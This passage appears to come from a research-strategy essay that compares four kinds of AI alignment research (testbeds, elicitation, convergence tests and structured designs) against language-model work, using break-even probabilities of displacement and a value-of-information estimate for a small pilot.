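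Some researchers count such gains as an advantage. Arb describes the "neglected approaches" agenda, associated with the company AE Studio, which aims to find methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. Developers have a reason to adopt such methods, which helps answer the objection that nobody would use a structured design. The same speed-up could therefore raise $b$ through adoption, but also lower it by making planners arrive sooner. No experiment described here shows which effect would be larger.

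The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further, arguing in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* that alignment research is simply capabilities research that fixes particular bugs, much as aviation safety improves by fixing particular problems. He doubts that researchers will find anything deep without contact with the systems. If he is right, $b$ is lower for any work done before powerful planners exist. His argument is stronger against general theories than against testbeds, because small planners already exist and researchers can study their failures.

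### The four bets compared

The values of $a$ and $b$ in the next table are judgements that take into account neglectedness, waiting, ageing and side effects. They apply to the first few researcher-years. For language-model work, $A=10$ throughout, and $B$ ranges from 4 to 8 with a central value of 6. The break-even column gives the central result first, then the results when all the inputs are set in the bet's favour and when they are all set against it.

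| Bet | $a$ | $b$ | Break-even $p$ | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | 8 (6–9) | 25 (15–35) | 10% (3–36%) | Work with any planner design; can test elicitation methods meant for language models; fill a gap in tests under search |
| Elicitation without language | 7 (5–8) | 22 (12–40) | 16% (5–56%) | Probes already work on several agents; some methods also help with what language models don't put into words; assistants could do much of it later |
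| Convergence tests | 5 (3–7) | 18 (10–30) | 29% (10–78%) | Very few safety researchers; a good map saves labels but copies their errors; fine details may not converge |
| Structured latent designs | 2 (1–3) | 12 (5–25) | 57% (25% to never) | Developers may not adopt them; other researchers already build them; highest capability risk |

From best to worst, the four bets rank as testbeds, elicitation, convergence tests and structured designs. Only the first two have central thresholds within the 1% to 18% range, and both are in its upper half. A reader who thinks displacement has a 5% chance by 2031 would therefore reject all four bets on the central thresholds.

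Testbeds rank first mainly because they would still be valuable if language models persist. Language-model researchers also need cases where a method fits every easy label but fails on hidden tampering. If the room proved less useful to them, so that $a$ fell from 8 to 6, its threshold would rise from 10% to 17%, about the same as elicitation's.

Work on matching variables to concepts has another source of value that doesn't depend on displacement. Arb notes that "guaranteed-safe AI", which aims to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal specification, requires solving the ontology problem but not eliciting latent knowledge. This supports a higher $a$ for that work, provided somebody pursues guaranteed-safe AI whichever architecture becomes dominant.

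The value of elicitation is less certain because its methods might not work on whatever replaces language models. Arb lists a small agenda based on the assumption that probes and steering will fail if later AI runs on a very different physical substrate, such as brain-like hardware. This problem doesn't arise for planners like LeWorldModel, because their latent states are ordinary vectors.

Convergence research could be worth more than its central value. The entry on natural abstractions describes a plan to find the part of an AI that acts like a utility function and redirect it to human values, using concepts the AI already has. If this worked, it would nearly solve ontology identification. But the comparisons between vision and language models showed little agreement on fine details, so success on this scale seems unlikely.

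#### Including hybrids

The two-outcome model leaves out hybrids, which are more likely than full replacement. Let $h$ be the probability of a hybrid, $C$ the value of language-model work in that case and $c$ the value of the bet. The bet then wins when

$$p(b-B)+h(c-C)>(1-p-h)(A-a).$$

Suppose $h=20\%$, $C=8$, and a testbed is worth $c=12$ because it can reveal what the hybrid's language readout leaves out. With the table's other central values, the testbed's break-even probability falls from 10% to about 4%. This result still depends on a judgement about $c$, but it shows that someone can doubt LeCun's forecast and still have a good reason to build the testbed.

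### When to run a convergence test first

Convergence tests rank third as a long programme, but a small test might be worth running early. If it showed that simple maps can translate hard concepts between planners, elicitation would be more valuable, because one good probe could work on many systems.

Suppose we are choosing between elicitation and language-model work, and a pilot that takes one researcher-year always gives the right answer. Suppose also that the maps have a one-in-four chance of working. If they work, $b$ for elicitation is 40, and if they don't, it is 16. The average is 22, as in the table.

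At $p=10\%$, a year of language-model work is worth 9.6 and a year of elicitation is worth 8.5 on average, so researchers should not switch to elicitation without the pilot. If the pilot succeeds, elicitation is worth 10.3 and switching gains 0.7 per researcher-year. The pilot has a 25% chance of success, so the expected gain is $0.25\times0.7=0.175$ per later researcher-year. As research, the pilot is worth 6.3, which is 3.3 less than the language-model work it would replace. It is therefore worth doing if its result would guide more than $3.3/0.175\approx19$ later researcher-years.

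| Probability of displacement | Better choice without the pilot | How the pilot could change it | Later researcher-years needed to justify the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Language-model work | No result could change it | The pilot is never worth it for its information |
| 10% | Language-model work | Success favours elicitation | About 19 |
| 18% | Elicitation | Failure favours language-model work | About 5 |

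A small pilot is worth running first only if its result could change what people do next, which here requires the probability that language models are displaced to be more than a few percent. A real pilot would also give some wrong answers, which would raise the number of researcher-years needed later, but it could also inform decisions about structured designs.

The pilot would need a simulator that contains a hard concept, because finding that two planners both encode the position of a block would change very little. It would therefore be sensible to build a plain version of the room first, with one camera and one kind of fake, and run the convergence pilot there. The results would help decide how much to spend on elicitation. More elaborate versions of the room, and any programme on structured designs, could wait for those results.

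### The input that divides the two sides

People who would keep nearly all effort on language models usually argue that advanced AI will probably descend from them and that most alternatives look even less productive. Some would still accept a little work on unlikely scenarios if its supporters argued for it carefully. Arb summarizes the case for iterative alignment as resting on the assumption that language models might scale to AGI and that they learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology". This supports a high $A$. But a planner that never processes human text is much less likely to learn such an ontology, which implies a low $B$ unless the methods transfer for other reasons.

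Supporters of neglected approaches think the field puts too much effort into evaluating current models and demonstrating their failures. They consider this work useful but doubt that it will lead to a solution for far more capable systems. They would probably assign lower values to $A$ and $B$, and they expect extra work on unusual ideas to be worthwhile because so few people have tried them.

The two sides also disagree about how likely displacement is, but that matters less than it seems. Return to the starting case and multiply the bet's values, $a=3$ and $b=12$, by a factor $k$ for neglectedness. The bet beats language-model work when

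$$k>\frac{10(1-p)+4p}{3(1-p)+12p}.$$

The bet is worth making only if $k$ is above 3.2 at $p=1\%$, or above 1.9 at $p=18\%$. Someone who thinks neglected work yields four times as much per person as language-model work should therefore accept the bet even at 1%, while someone who thinks it yields no more should reject it anywhere in that range. The probability of displacement changes the decision only for people whose $k$ lies between about two and three.

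Two or three people could learn something about $k$ by building the plain version of the room and giving it to researchers who work on language models. If those researchers used it to find a flaw in one of their own elicitation methods within a year, that would be good evidence for a high $a$. If they had no use for it, the testbed's value would depend entirely on language models being displaced, and at the probabilities of displacement people defend, it would probably be worth less than more language-model work.
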